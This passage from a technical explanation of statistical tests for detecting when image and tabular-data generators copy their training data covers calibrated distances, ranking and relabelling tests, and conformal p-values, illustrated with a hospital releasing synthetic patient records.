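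Steier and colleagues also write that a ratio "significantly higher" for the training set than for held-out data indicates a leak. This is backwards, since a copy has an unusually low ratio to the training set.

The ratio test can also miss a copy whose source appears twice in the training set, because $d_1$ and $d_2$ are then almost equal and their ratio is close to 1. To avoid this, *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) removes near-duplicates from the ImageNet training set before the search. The test then flagged few of the generated images under the condition $1.82\,d_1 < d_2$.

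### The calibrated distance

Nasr and colleagues use more neighbours. Their calibrated distance divides the distance to the nearest training image by a multiple of the average distance to the $n$ nearest:

$$\ell = \frac{d_1}{\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k}$$

They set $n = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so a value below 1 means that the nearest image is less than half as far away as the average of the nearest 50. This separates the true copy, which has one neighbour much closer than the rest, from the blue sky, which has many neighbours at similar distances. One duplicate has little effect because it contributes only one of the 50 distances in the average.

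To see how the tests differ, suppose the training set records only survival in months. Its eight values are a dense cluster at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, an isolated patient at 40, and one patient entered twice at 70. The generator produces three copies with a noise of 0.1 and two new records. With so few patients, the calibrated distance uses $n = 3$, and the test flags a record if this distance is below 1.

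| Generated record | $d_1$ | Local spacing | $d_1/d_2$ | Calibrated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1, copy from the cluster | 0.1 | 1, flagged | 0.11, flagged | 0.29, flagged |
| 12.45, new record in the cluster | 0.45 | 1, flagged | 0.82, passed | 1.10, passed |
| 40.1, copy of the isolated patient | 0.1 | 26, flagged | 0.004, flagged | 0.01, flagged |
| 52, new record in a gap | 12 | 26, flagged | 0.67, passed | 1.50, passed |
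| 70.1, copy of the duplicated patient | 0.1 | 0, passed | 1.00, passed | 0.02, flagged |

The authenticity rule and the one-third rule both miss the copy of the duplicated patient. The authenticity rule also flags both new records, which the one-third rule passes. The calibrated distance classifies all five records correctly. A plain cutoff at a distance of 0.2 would too, because every copy here has the same noise. If the hospital deletes the second entry at 70, all the tests flag 70.1.

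The calibrated distance fails if the training set contains enough duplicates of the copied record. If the patient at 70 had appeared three times, all three neighbours of 70.1 would be that patient. Each distance would be 0.1, the calibrated distance would be 2, and the copy would pass the test.

More generally, suppose a training image appears $m$ times, a copy lies at distance $d$ from it, and the other neighbours are all at distance $R$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the test flags the copy only if

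$$\frac{d}{R} < \frac{n-m}{2n-m}$$

For $n = 50$, the limit is 0.49 for an image that appears once and one third for an image that appears 25 times. An image that appears 50 times or more is never flagged. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, which is above this cutoff of 50. For that model, they instead generated 500 images from each caption with different random starting noise, and predicted copying if at least ten were nearly identical.

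The calibrated distance also needs data with many dimensions. In a low-dimensional table, the 50th neighbour is much farther away than the first, even for an authentic record. With evenly scattered data, the tests flag these shares of authentic samples:

| Dimensions | Authenticity rule | One-third rule | Calibrated distance below 1, $n = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 11% | over 99% |
| 5 | 56% | 0.4% | about 46% |
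| 10 | 52% | 0.002% | about 2% |

A hospital with a handful of columns would have to use far fewer neighbours or a much lower cutoff.

### What the calibrated distance has found

On CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues identified 1,280 training images that their own diffusion models had reproduced, about 2.5% of the dataset. They also drew a million images from each of seven models that others had trained. Two diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 training images, while five GANs reproduced between 49 and 150.

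Stein and colleagues applied the calibrated distance to 100,000 images from each of 41 generators. Most of the 13 CIFAR-10 generators produced pixel-level copies of training images, and the more complex models tended to copy more. They found no conclusive pixel-level copies on ImageNet, FFHQ (faces) or LSUN-Bedroom (bedroom photographs). Some generated ImageNet and bedroom images matched the content of a training image but not its pixels.

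This negative result is narrow in scope. Majhi and Bagchi's experiment with Stable Diffusion shows that a model can reproduce many layouts but few exact pixels. Stein and colleagues also note that their search was not designed to find images assembled from parts of several training images.

Nasr and colleagues reported that their results were not sensitive to $n$ and $\alpha$, but Stein and colleagues changed the number of neighbours to suit the data, using 50 for three of the datasets. ImageNet has fewer examples of each class, so they used three neighbours there and searched only within the class. Some matches were still doubtful because the generated image was no more like the training image than that image's near-duplicates were, so they did not report a total for the complex datasets. They recommend the calibrated distance over the automated scores they tested, including the authenticity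 score, but describe the work as labour-intensive.

Plain images can still cause false alarms. *SolidMark* (2025) reports a test on 5,000 images from diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, with the original settings of $n = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The images with the lowest calibrated distances were mostly of a single colour. The researchers then divided each image into small patches and used the largest distance between patches, much as Nasr and colleagues did for Stable Diffusion.

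More recent work combines several distances with human judgement. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) generated 200,000 images from a diffusion model and used SSCD and the calibrated distance to select the images most likely to be copies. It then confirmed 126 copies by eye, or about six in every 10,000 images generated.

### Scores from inside a diffusion model

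Some scores detect copying from the diffusion model itself instead of from distances between images. At each step of generation, the model's network predicts the noise to remove. One score, which Majhi and Bagchi list among current detectors, measures how much a prompt changes this prediction, since prompts that trigger copies tend to change it unusually strongly. Another estimates the local dimension, the number of independent ways an image could vary and still be a likely output. Copies have a low local dimension, but so do simple images, so *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering* compares copies with authentic images that compress to a similar file size. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how sharply the training loss curves around the training images, which requires those images but no generated samples. All three scores require access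 to the network, so someone with only the published images can't compute them. The hospital could if its generator is a diffusion model, but it would still have to search the training set to find which patient a suspicious record copies.

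## Tests that compare the training set with held-out data

Distances from synthetic records to the training set are easier to interpret when compared with distances to held-out patients. If the hospital sets aside a random half of its patients before training, a generator that has learned only general patterns will produce records near training patients about as often as near held-out patients. If its records fall near training patients more often than chance explains, the generator has retained something specific about those patients.

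Several tests build on this idea but compare different things, which affects whether a positive result is evidence of copying, overfitting or neither.

### Ranking the distances

Meehan and colleagues ask whether generated records lie closer to the training set than held-out records do. With $g$ generated and $h$ held-out records, their test has four steps:

1. Measure the distance from every generated record, and from every held-out record, to its nearest training record.
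2. Sort all $g+h$ distances together and number them from 1, starting with the smallest.
3. Add up the ranks of the generated records, $R$, and subtract the smallest value this sum could have: $U = R - g(g+1)/2$.
4. Convert the result to a z-score:

$$Z_U = \frac{U - gh/2}{\sqrt{gh(g+h+1)/12}}$$

The Mann-Whitney statistic $U$ counts the pairs of one generated record and one held-out record in which the generated record is farther from the training set. The null hypothesis is that this happens in half of all pairs. If it holds and both samples have more than 20 records, $Z_U$ roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A strongly negative $Z_U$ indicates copying, and a strongly positive one indicates underfitting.

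Suppose four synthetic records lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.3, and four held-out patients at 0.8, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0. The synthetic records have ranks 1, 2, 4 and 6, which sum to 13, so $U = 13 - 10 = 3$. The synthetic record is farther in only 3 of the 16 pairs, and $Z_U$ is −1.4. With 400 records in each group and the same proportion of pairs, $Z_U$ would be −15. The score therefore measures the strength of the evidence, and two scores are comparable only if the sample sizes are similar.

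The test is not very sensitive to rare copies. If a share $c$ of the synthetic records are near-exact copies and the rest resemble held-out patients perfectly, the expected score is about

$$-c\,\sqrt{\frac{3gh}{g+h+1}}$$

With 10,000 records on each side and 100 copies, the expected score is −1.2, which falls short of the usual 5% cutoff of −1.645. If the other 9,900 synthetic records are slightly unrealistic, so that they are farther from the training data than a held-out patient in 50.5% of pairs instead of 50%, the expected score is zero.

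Meehan and colleagues anticipated this cancellation. A generator can copy in one region and underfit in another, so they divide the data into cells with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around $k$ centres, and compute $Z_U$ separately in each cell. On handwritten digits, one of their VAEs scored −8.5 in one cell and +3.3 in another. The summary score, $C_T$, is a weighted average over the cells:

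$$C_T = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, Z_{U,c}}{\sum_c w_c}$$

The weight $w_c$ is the share of held-out records in cell $c$. The average leaves out cells with too few generated records, and in their experiments every cell had at least 20 samples. Averaging reduces chance variation. With three equal cells, the standard deviation of $C_T$ under the null is about 0.58, so a $C_T$ of −1 is stronger evidence than a $Z_U$ of −1.

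The number of held-out records limits the number of cells. Meehan and colleagues tested BigGAN, an image generator, on three ImageNet classes with only 50 held-out images each, which allowed three cells per class. $C_T$ stayed below zero until they raised BigGAN's truncation threshold almost to its maximum, which makes the images more varied but lowers their quality. They concluded that BigGAN places too much probability near its training images. But a low threshold also makes the images more typical, and typical images may lie close to many real ones without copying any.

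### Comparing probabilities around each training point

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, two of whom had helped to devise the ranking test, built an example in which the test fails to detect copying. The real data form two interlocking half-moons in a plane, and the training set has 2,000 points. With probability $\rho$, the generator picks one of 20 particular training points and moves it by at most 0.02. Otherwise it takes a fresh real point and moves it by up to 0.25. These other samples imitate the data poorly and lie too far from the training set, so they offset the copies in the test.

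The table gives the median p-value over ten runs. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. For the ranking test with cells, the researchers used the cell with the lowest score.

| Test | Perfect generator | 10% copies | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, no cells | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.026 |
| Ranking, 10 cells | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
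| Ranking, 20 cells | 0.035 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Ratio of probabilities | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Using more cells helps detect copies, but less than the table suggests. The test reports the lowest p-value across cells, and the lowest of 20 independent p-values has a median of 0.034. Even a perfect generator therefore has a median of 0.035 with 20 cells. Multiplying by 20 corrects for this and raises the p-value at 30% copies to 0.1, which is not significant.

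The method in the last row uses the definition of a copy given earlier. With $p(B)$ and $q(B)$ for the probability of a ball $B$ under the real data and the generator, a sample copies a training point if some ball centred on that point contains the sample and satisfies

$$q(B) \ge \lambda\, p(B) \quad\text{and}\quad p(B) \le \gamma$$

The copy rate is the probability that a generated sample is a copy of at least one training point. If the real data are continuous, the copy rate is 0 for a perfect generator and 1 for a generator that draws at random from its training set.

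This definition is closely related to the likelihood ratio from the mixture model. Suppose that a share $A$ of the generator's samples are authentic and follow the real distribution. With $\Lambda$ again the density of authentic samples divided by the density of copies, the ratio of the generator's density to the real density is

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = A + \frac{1-A}{\Lambda(x)}$$

This ratio is at least $\lambda$ exactly when $\Lambda(x)$ is at most $(1-A)/(\lambda - A)$. A cutoff on one ratio is therefore a cutoff on the other, except that Bhattacharjee and colleagues average over a ball instead of using the density at a single point. In any ball that meets the condition, copies make up at least a fraction $1 - A/\lambda$ of the generated samples. This fraction is at least 95% when $\lambda = 20$ and at least half when $\lambda = 2$.

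To estimate the copy rate, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a very large sample from the generator.
2. For each training point, find the largest ball in which the share of generated samples is at least $\lambda$ times the estimated share of real data, and the latter is at most $\gamma$. The only radii worth checking are those at which another generated sample enters the ball.
3. Draw a fresh sample from the generator, and report the share that falls in any of these balls.

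Unlike the other tests in this section, the algorithm needs no held-out data, because it estimates $p(B)$ from the training set alone. For the half-moons, the researchers set $\gamma$ to 1/4,000, so the largest permitted ball contains half a training point on average, not counting the one at its centre. That is too few to estimate the ball's probability by counting, so the algorithm starts with a larger ball, whose radius $r$ is chosen to enclose 400 training points. It then multiplies the larger ball's probability by $(s/r)^k$ to estimate the probability of a smaller ball of radius $s$, where $k$ is the number of directions in which the data vary locally.

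Scaling down to a tenth of the radius divides the probability by 100,000 if $k$ is 5 and by a million if $k$ is 6. An error of one in $k$ therefore changes the ratio of probabilities by a factor of ten, enough to make copying look much more or less common than it is.

The guarantee concerns the copy rate as a whole. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is at most $\epsilon$ below the true copy rate for slightly stricter values of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, and at most $\epsilon$ above the rate for slightly looser ones. In $d$ dimensions, the number of training points required is of the order of

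$$\frac{d}{\epsilon^2 p_\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{d}{\delta\,\epsilon\, p_\epsilon}$$

Here $p_\epsilon$ is the probability below which every ball closely obeys the scaling assumption. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a data requirement that grows in proportion to $1/p_\epsilon$. The hospital doesn't know $p_\epsilon$, so it can't use the formula to check whether 10,000 patients are enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues regard the result as a proof that the estimate converges as the data grow.

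The p-values in the table also relied on knowing the real distribution, because the researchers drew 1,000 new training sets from it to see what the algorithm outputs for a perfect generator. A hospital cannot draw new training sets this way.

The definition can also count samples as copies when the generator has only concentrated its output on one spot. For example, the shrunken model from the experiment with five clusters outputs only the five cluster centres. With 1,000 training points and $\gamma$ at half a percent, a given centre has about a 99% chance of lying in a permitted ball around some training point. The generator puts a fifth of its output in that ball, at least 40 times what the real data would put there. Every sample from that centre then counts as a copy, although the model would have produced the same point with any other training set.

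### The share of records nearest to a training record

Vendors of synthetic tables often use a simpler comparison. For each synthetic record, find the nearest real record in the training and held-out sets together, and report how often it belongs to the training set. Sidorenko, Platzer and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Synthetic Tabular Data*, describe the version that the synthetic-data company MOSTLY AI uses. It writes each record out as a line of text, turns the text into 384 numbers with a small language model, and computes

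$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g} I_i$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if the nearest training record is closer than the nearest held-out record, 0 if it is farther, and 0.5 if the two are equally close. A share well above one half means that the synthetic data lean towards the training set.

The benchmark of one half requires two sets of equal size, which Sidorenko and colleagues assume. Many hospitals will want to train on most of their patients. With $n_T$ training and $n_H$ held-out patients in a random split, each real patient is equally likely to be in any position, so the expected share for a generator that retains nothing specific is

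$$\pi = \frac{n_T}{n_T + n_H}$$

With 10,000 training patients and 2,000 held-out ones, $\pi$ is 83.3%, so an analyst who used 50% as the baseline would wrongly conclude that a generator with a share near 83.3% was severely overfitted. In a coarse table where many patients have identical rows, the distances to the nearest training patient and the nearest held-out patient are often equal, and counting each tie as 0.5 pulls the share towards one half. It is better to count each tie as the fraction of the tied patients who are in the training set.

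If the authentic records have no lean, the share of copies $c$ follows from the same correction as for the authenticity score, with $\pi$ in place of the false-alarm rate:

$$c = \frac{\text{share} - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

In the hospital's case, 100 copies among 10,000 records would raise the share only from 83.3% to 83.5%. The hospital could instead compare its 2,000 held-out patients with 2,000 randomly chosen training patients, which would return the benchmark to one half. But that comparison would leave out four-fifths of the copied patients.

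A high share can also occur with few exact copies. SMOTE, an old method for enlarging small datasets, makes each new record by interpolating between two training records. A large share of its records would therefore be closer to the training set than to the held-out data, even though each blends two records. *Creation begins with understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten table generators on twelve datasets, and SMOTE did worst on a measure of distance to the closest training record.

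Treating the samples as independent makes the margin of error too small. One of the GANs that Majhi and Bagchi tested had been trained on only 50 images, and 83.6% of its 500 samples fell nearer to one of those images than to one of 50 held-out images. If the samples were independent, this would be 15 standard deviations above one half. But there are only 100 real images, and many samples share the same nearest one. If a few images that are nearest to many samples happen to be in the training set, the percentage rises sharply without any overfitting. A test that allows for this gave a p-value of 0.011, which is significant but much less extreme.

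### Relabelling the real data

Majhi and Bagchi obtained that p-value by relabelling. For $m$ training and $m$ held-out records, the procedure is:

1. Choose a statistic that is larger when the generated samples are closer to the training records than to the held-out ones, such as the share above, and compute it.
2. Pool the $2m$ real records, relabel a random half of them "training" and the rest "held-out", and compute the statistic again. The generated samples stay the same.
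3. Repeat step 2 $B$ times, and count the relabellings whose statistic is at least as large as the original. Call this number $b$.
4. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

If the hospital relabels its patients 199 times and three relabellings match or exceed the original statistic, the p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. The smallest possible value with 199 relabellings is 0.005.

The null hypothesis is that, given the generated samples, the real records are exchangeable between the two labels. The true labelling is then one more random labelling, so the original statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ values. The chance that it ranks in the top 5% is therefore at most 5%, and likewise for any other level. Ties can only raise the p-value, because step 3 counts them against rejection. This holds for any sample size, shape of data or choice of statistic, so the test is exact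 for a small hospital as well as a large one. It also works for sets of unequal size if every relabelling keeps the two sizes fixed.

The test does require the null hypothesis to describe a generator that retains nothing specific about its training patients. Splitting the patients at random guarantees this. If the hospital instead holds out its most recent patients, their treatments may differ from those of earlier patients, and even a generator that has learned only general patterns will then produce samples more like the earlier group. Preprocessing can cause a similar problem. The hospital can safely scale its columns using all the real patients, because relabelling doesn't change the pool. If it scales them using only the training patients, it has to redo the scaling after every relabelling.

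If a patient has records in both the training set and the held-out set, a synthetic copy of one of the training records also lies near a held-out record, and the test loses power. The hospital should put all of a patient's records in the same set, and keep them together when it relabels the data.

For a model that someone else has trained, a random split may not exist. Majhi and Bagchi had none for Stable Diffusion, so they compared 61 training images the model was known to reproduce with 61 similar training images it had not memorised. For samples from the prompts that trigger copying, the test rejected the null with each of five sets of comparison images. As a check, they repeated the test with samples from ordinary prompts. Most statistics were then not significant, but $Z_U$ still was, which means the two sets of real images were not fully interchangeable.

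### A generator that never saw the training set

The ranking test and the relabelling test use the same three datasets but have different null hypotheses. The ranking test's null hypothesis is that generated samples are as far from the training set as held-out samples are. A generator can violate this hypothesis without access to the training set.

Majhi and Bagchi demonstrate this with real data drawn from a ten-dimensional normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. They drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points, then 500 samples from each of four artificial generators. Three generators sample from normal distributions of different widths and never use the training set. The fourth produces a fifth of its samples by copying a training point and adding a little noise. The relabelling test uses the share of samples that are closer to a training point than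 to any held-out point.

| Generator | Mean distance to training set | $Z_U$ | Relabelling p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.7 | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Standard deviation 1.0 | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation 1.3 | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviation 1.0, 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

Held-out points were 2.14 from the training set on average. The narrow generator's samples are closer because they stay near the centre of the data, where they are close to every real point, whether or not it is in the training set. Relabelling the real points therefore makes no difference. The ranking test compares the samples only with the training set, so it wrongly indicates copying, with a p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-23}$. Its score for this generator is more extreme than its score for the generator that does copy.

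More data would make the error worse. Majhi and Bagchi prove that, for such a generator, $Z_U$ tends to minus infinity as the numbers of generated and held-out samples grow. The test is valid for its stated null, since the samples are closer to the training set than held-out data are, but it is a mistake to interpret this as copying.

Smaller cells would help in principle, because a narrow and a wide bell curve look much the same within a small enough region. But 200 held-out points can fill at most ten cells with 20 points each, and in ten dimensions those cells are large.

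Stein and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiment with five clusters in a plane. They also proposed a modified score that swaps the roles of the training set and the generated samples. It ranks the distances from training points to their nearest generated sample against the distances from held-out points to theirs.

| Artificial model | $C_T$ | Modified $C_T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −0.2 | 0.1 |
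| Shrunken to the five cluster centres | −16.1 | −0.9 |
| Pure copier | −25.3 | −16.7 |
| Clusters 1.5 times too wide | 7.2 | −0.6 |
| Clusters 3 times too wide | 15.2 | 0.2 |
| Clusters 4.5 times too wide | 18.4 | 1.4 |

The original score separates the shrunken model from the perfect one almost as strongly as it separates the copier from the perfect one, while the modified score flags only the copier. The swap works because it treats training and held-out points alike. If the split is random and the generator retains nothing specific to its training points, the two sets of distances are exchangeable, so the normal curve is the right reference for the score in each cell. The modified score is in effect a relabelling test that uses a formula instead of relabelling the points.

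This score barely changes when a generator repeatedly copies a few training points, because each training point contributes only one distance. For example, copying the same 20 patients thousands of times changes only 20 of 10,000 distances.

Results for real generators follow the same pattern. In the DINOv2 embedding, all 13 CIFAR-10 generators had a $C_T$ between +43 and +69, which would mean severe underfitting, although most of them produced some pixel-level copies. The version of DiT-XL-2 with more realistic but less varied pictures scored −43 on ImageNet, where the search for pixel-level copies found no conclusive case. Its modified score was −5.2. Stein and colleagues also recomputed $C_T$ with half of the test set in place of the training set, and the scores barely changed, as with the authenticity score. They prefer the modified score to both $C_T$ and the authenticity score, but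 found that it still doesn't track the amount of copying well.

### Twenty-nine generators

Majhi and Bagchi's results for 29 generators show how often such tests confuse overfitting with copying. The researchers examined 17 small diffusion models and 13 GANs and VAEs, trained on between 50 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They set aside one borderline model, which made 24 copies in 500 samples. By the quarter-spacing cutoff described earlier, four diffusion models, trained on 100 to 500 images, made between 103 and 483 copies each, and 24 models made almost none.

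The tests were repeated with two kinds of held-out images, those in CIFAR-10's official test set and those in its training set that the model had never used. Only the second kind was split from the model's training data at random. Three models were trained on all 50,000 training images, so their tests used only the official test set.

They also tried two statistics that respond only to near-duplicates. The near-duplicate count is the number of samples within the quarter-spacing cutoff of a training image, minus the number that close to a held-out image. The small-scale mass counts distinct images instead of samples and sums the result over all cutoffs from zero to a quarter of the spacing. To compute it, they draw a ball around every sample and every real image and count the separate regions where the two sets of balls overlap.

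Every test detected all four copiers, with either kind of held-out data. The other 24 models separated the tests:

| Statistic | Reference | Rejections, official test set | Rejections, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_U$ | normal curve | 12 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Share nearest to a training image | relabelling | 7 | 7 |
| $Z_U$ | relabelling | 5 | 5 |
| $C_T$ | relabelling | 6 | 4 |
| Small-scale mass | relabelling | 0 | 1 |
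| Near-duplicate count | relabelling | 0 | 0 |

Using the normal curve is the worst choice because it assumes that $Z_U$ averages zero when there is no copying. Under relabelling, $Z_U$ averaged −10.8 for diffusion models trained on 200 images and more than +14 for one of the GANs. These averages were not zero because the diffusion samples were closer to all real images than real images are to each other, while the GAN's samples were farther away.

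Relabelling removes that error, but the test based on the share still rejects for seven models that copy almost nothing. These rejections are correct, because an overfitted generator does depend on its particular training images. The clearest case is the GAN trained on 50 images. Its samples strongly tended to be closer to those images than to held-out ones, yet none came within the cutoff of any training image. Measures of average closeness combine small differences across all 500 samples, so they detect overfitting as readily as copying.

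The near-duplicate count does not respond to such leans. If no sample comes within the cutoff of any real image, the count is zero under every relabelling, and the p-value is 1. Using the count instead of the share removed seven rejections and added none. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.016. The test based on the small-scale mass rejected the null for one model on the random split, but a test at the 5% level should reject about one in 20 true nulls.

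This comparison somewhat favours the count, because the experiment defines a copy with almost the same cutoff that the count uses. A model with very few samples inside the cutoff is classed as not copying, and it also gives the count very little to detect. The experiment therefore shows that average closeness is a poor guide to near-duplicates, but not that a quarter of the spacing is the right limit for a copy. The count would miss a generator that reproduced patients with slightly larger changes, and only the share might detect it.

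Individual results can also depend on the choice of held-out images. For one diffusion model trained on 5,000 images, the p-value for the share was 0.016 with the official test set and 0.77 with the random split. The total stayed at seven because the p-value for another model, trained on 1,000 images, fell from 0.08 to 0.02.

### How few copies a test can detect

Ignoring distant samples also makes rare copies easier to find. Majhi and Bagchi took a diffusion model that copies nothing and replaced some of its 500 samples with slightly noisy copies of different training images. They compared the samples with 1,000 training images and 1,000 unseen ones, repeating each setting five times. With ten copies, or 2% of the samples, the near-duplicate count and the small-scale mass rejected the null in every run. With five copies, each rejected it in three to five runs, depending on the noise. The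 share and $Z_U$ needed 50 copies to reject it in at least four runs.

Natural copies may be harder to detect than these artificial ones, which were designed to fall within the cutoff, with noise of at most a fifth of the spacing. The borderline model made 24 copies of 21 different images, yet its p-value for small-scale mass was 0.055 with the official test set and 0.02 with the random split.

Five copies are hard to detect because a relabelling can match the original count by chance. Suppose a generator copies $k$ different training patients and no other synthetic record is close to any real patient. A relabelling then matches the original count only if it labels all $k$ of those patients "training" again. With training and held-out sets of equal size, the probability of this is about $1/2^k$, which is 6% for four patients and 3% for five, so the count needs at least five copied patients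 to reach significance at the 5% level. With 10,000 training and 2,000 held-out patients, the probability is about $(5/6)^k$, and the minimum rises to 17.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many different patients the generator copied, not on how many copies it made. If the hospital's generator copied only the 62-year-old woman's record, even a thousand times, about half of all relabellings would still label her "training" when the two sets are the same size. The p-value would be about 0.5, and generating more records would not lower it.

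## Flagging individual samples at a known error rate

To decide which synthetic records to delete, the hospital needs a verdict on each record rather than on the whole generator. It should also know how often such verdicts are wrong. Any closeness score can provide both if the hospital also applies it to controls, which are samples that cannot be copies.

The null hypothesis is now that the record is authentic. With $N$ controls, the p-value of a record is

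$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls at least as extreme as the record}}{N+1}$$

where a more extreme score means a closer match to the training set. This is the formula from the relabelling test, with controls in place of relabellings, and the same argument applies: if the record is authentic and exchangeable with the controls, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(N+1)$, so with 99 controls even an exact copy gets 0.01.

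The false-alarm rate can be controlled with any score, but a poor score misses more copies. In the two-dimensional example with a noise of 0.05, suppose the hospital accepts false alarms on 1% of authentic records. It misses about 13% of copies if it ranks records by distance to the nearest training point, and a third if it first divides that distance by the local spacing.

### A worked example

Suppose the hospital uses the ratio of distance to local spacing anyway, because it has already computed both for the authenticity rule, which flags every ratio up to 1. It computes the same ratio for 99 held-out patients. The five smallest are 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.40. It then scores eight synthetic records:

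| Ratio | Controls with a ratio as small | p-value | Limit for 5% | Limit for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 0.70 | 15 | 0.16 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| 1.10 | 36 | 0.37 | 0.044 | 0.088 |
| 1.60 | 70 | 0.71 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

The hospital flags the first six records under the authenticity rule. It flags five if it uses a p-value cutoff of 0.05 or less, but that cutoff limits only the share of authentic records it flags, not the share of its flags that are wrong.

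The last two columns belong to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged records. For $m$ records and a target rate $q$:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th p-value with the limit $kq/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ whose p-value is within its limit, and flag the $k$ records with the smallest p-values.

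If all $m$ records were authentic, about $m \cdot kq/m = kq$ of them would have p-values below the $k$-th limit by chance, which is a share $q$ of the $k$ flagged records. With a target of 5%, the second p-value in the table is within its limit and no later one is, so the hospital flags two records. The first p-value exceeds its limit, but the hospital still flags that record because the second one qualifies.

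This calculation is cautious when many of the records are copies, since fewer authentic ones are left to cause false alarms. Storey's adaptive version first estimates the authentic share from the large p-values, which come mostly from authentic records:

$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{1 + \text{number of p-values above } \lambda}{m(1-\lambda)}$$

It then runs the procedure with a target of $q/\hat\pi_0$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, one p-value in the table is above $\lambda$, so the estimate is $2/4$, or 0.5. This raises the target from 5% to 10%, so the hospital flags five records instead of two.

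All eight p-values depend on the same 99 controls. If those patients happen to be unusually far from the training set, every p-value is too small. Bates, Candès and colleagues proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that both procedures still keep the false-discovery rate at or below its target if the scores have no ties and the authentic records are independent of each other and of the controls. Shared controls do raise the error rate of Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into a single test of whether any record is a copy. With three times as many records as controls, its error rate is about 20% instead of the nominal 5%.

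The guarantees are also averages over all the sets of controls the hospital might have drawn, but it has only one. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, use the same p-value to test whether language models have memorised passages of text. They calculate that with 5,000 controls and a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the true rate lies between 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of possible control sets.

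### How many controls the hospital needs

The minimum p-value also restricts the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. No p-value is below $1/(N+1)$, so the procedure can flag $k$ records only if

$$k \ge \frac{m}{q(N+1)}$$

With 10,000 synthetic records, 2,000 held-out patients and a target error rate of 5%, the procedure must flag at least 100 records or none, so fifty exact copies would normally go unflagged. With 10,000 held-out patients, the minimum falls to 20.

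More controls don't help if the copies are too noisy. In the earlier case of 100 copies among 10,000 records in two dimensions, with a noise of 0.05, a record exactly on a training point is 200 times as probable if it is a copy. This raises the odds that it is a copy from 1:99 to about 2:1. Even among the closest records, a third would be authentic, so the procedure would usually flag nothing at a target of 5%. If the noise were 0.01, ranking by distance would catch about 91 of the 100 copies, with about five false alarms.

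### Choosing the controls

Held-out patients are suitable controls only if they are exchangeable with the generator's authentic records. A blurred generator violates this assumption but does little harm, because its authentic records lie farther from the training set than new patients do. This makes the false-alarm rate lower than stated and leaves copies just as easy to flag.

A generator that is too concentrated is a bigger problem because, as in the ten-dimensional experiment, its records lie closer to the training set than held-out patients do, even if it copies nothing. The hospital would then flag authentic records more often than the stated rate. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions of the p-value for controls and candidates that differ in distribution, but the hospital would need to know how the two differ.

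Controls can also come from the generator's own output, as Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They generated images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and compared each one with the training set using the SSCD copy-detection embedding. They labelled an image authentic if its highest similarity was below 0.5 and a copy if it was above 0.9, and left out everything in between. A small network then scored each image at each of the 18 generation steps, using signals from inside the diffusion model.

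To avoid giving each image 18 chances of a false alarm, they took its highest score over all the steps and ranked it among the highest scores of 383 authentic images. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, this flagged 4.4% or 5.0% of the other authentic images, depending on the signal, and more than 99% of the copies. However, the experiment left out the borderline images, which are the hardest to classify. It also relied on knowing in advance which images were authentic, and the hospital has no such labels.

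The hospital could get similar controls without labels by scoring its synthetic records against a held-out set as large as the training set, as described earlier. These scores reflect any blur or concentration in the generator's output. These controls are only approximate, because the two sets contain different patients, and an overfitted generator would still cause extra false alarms.

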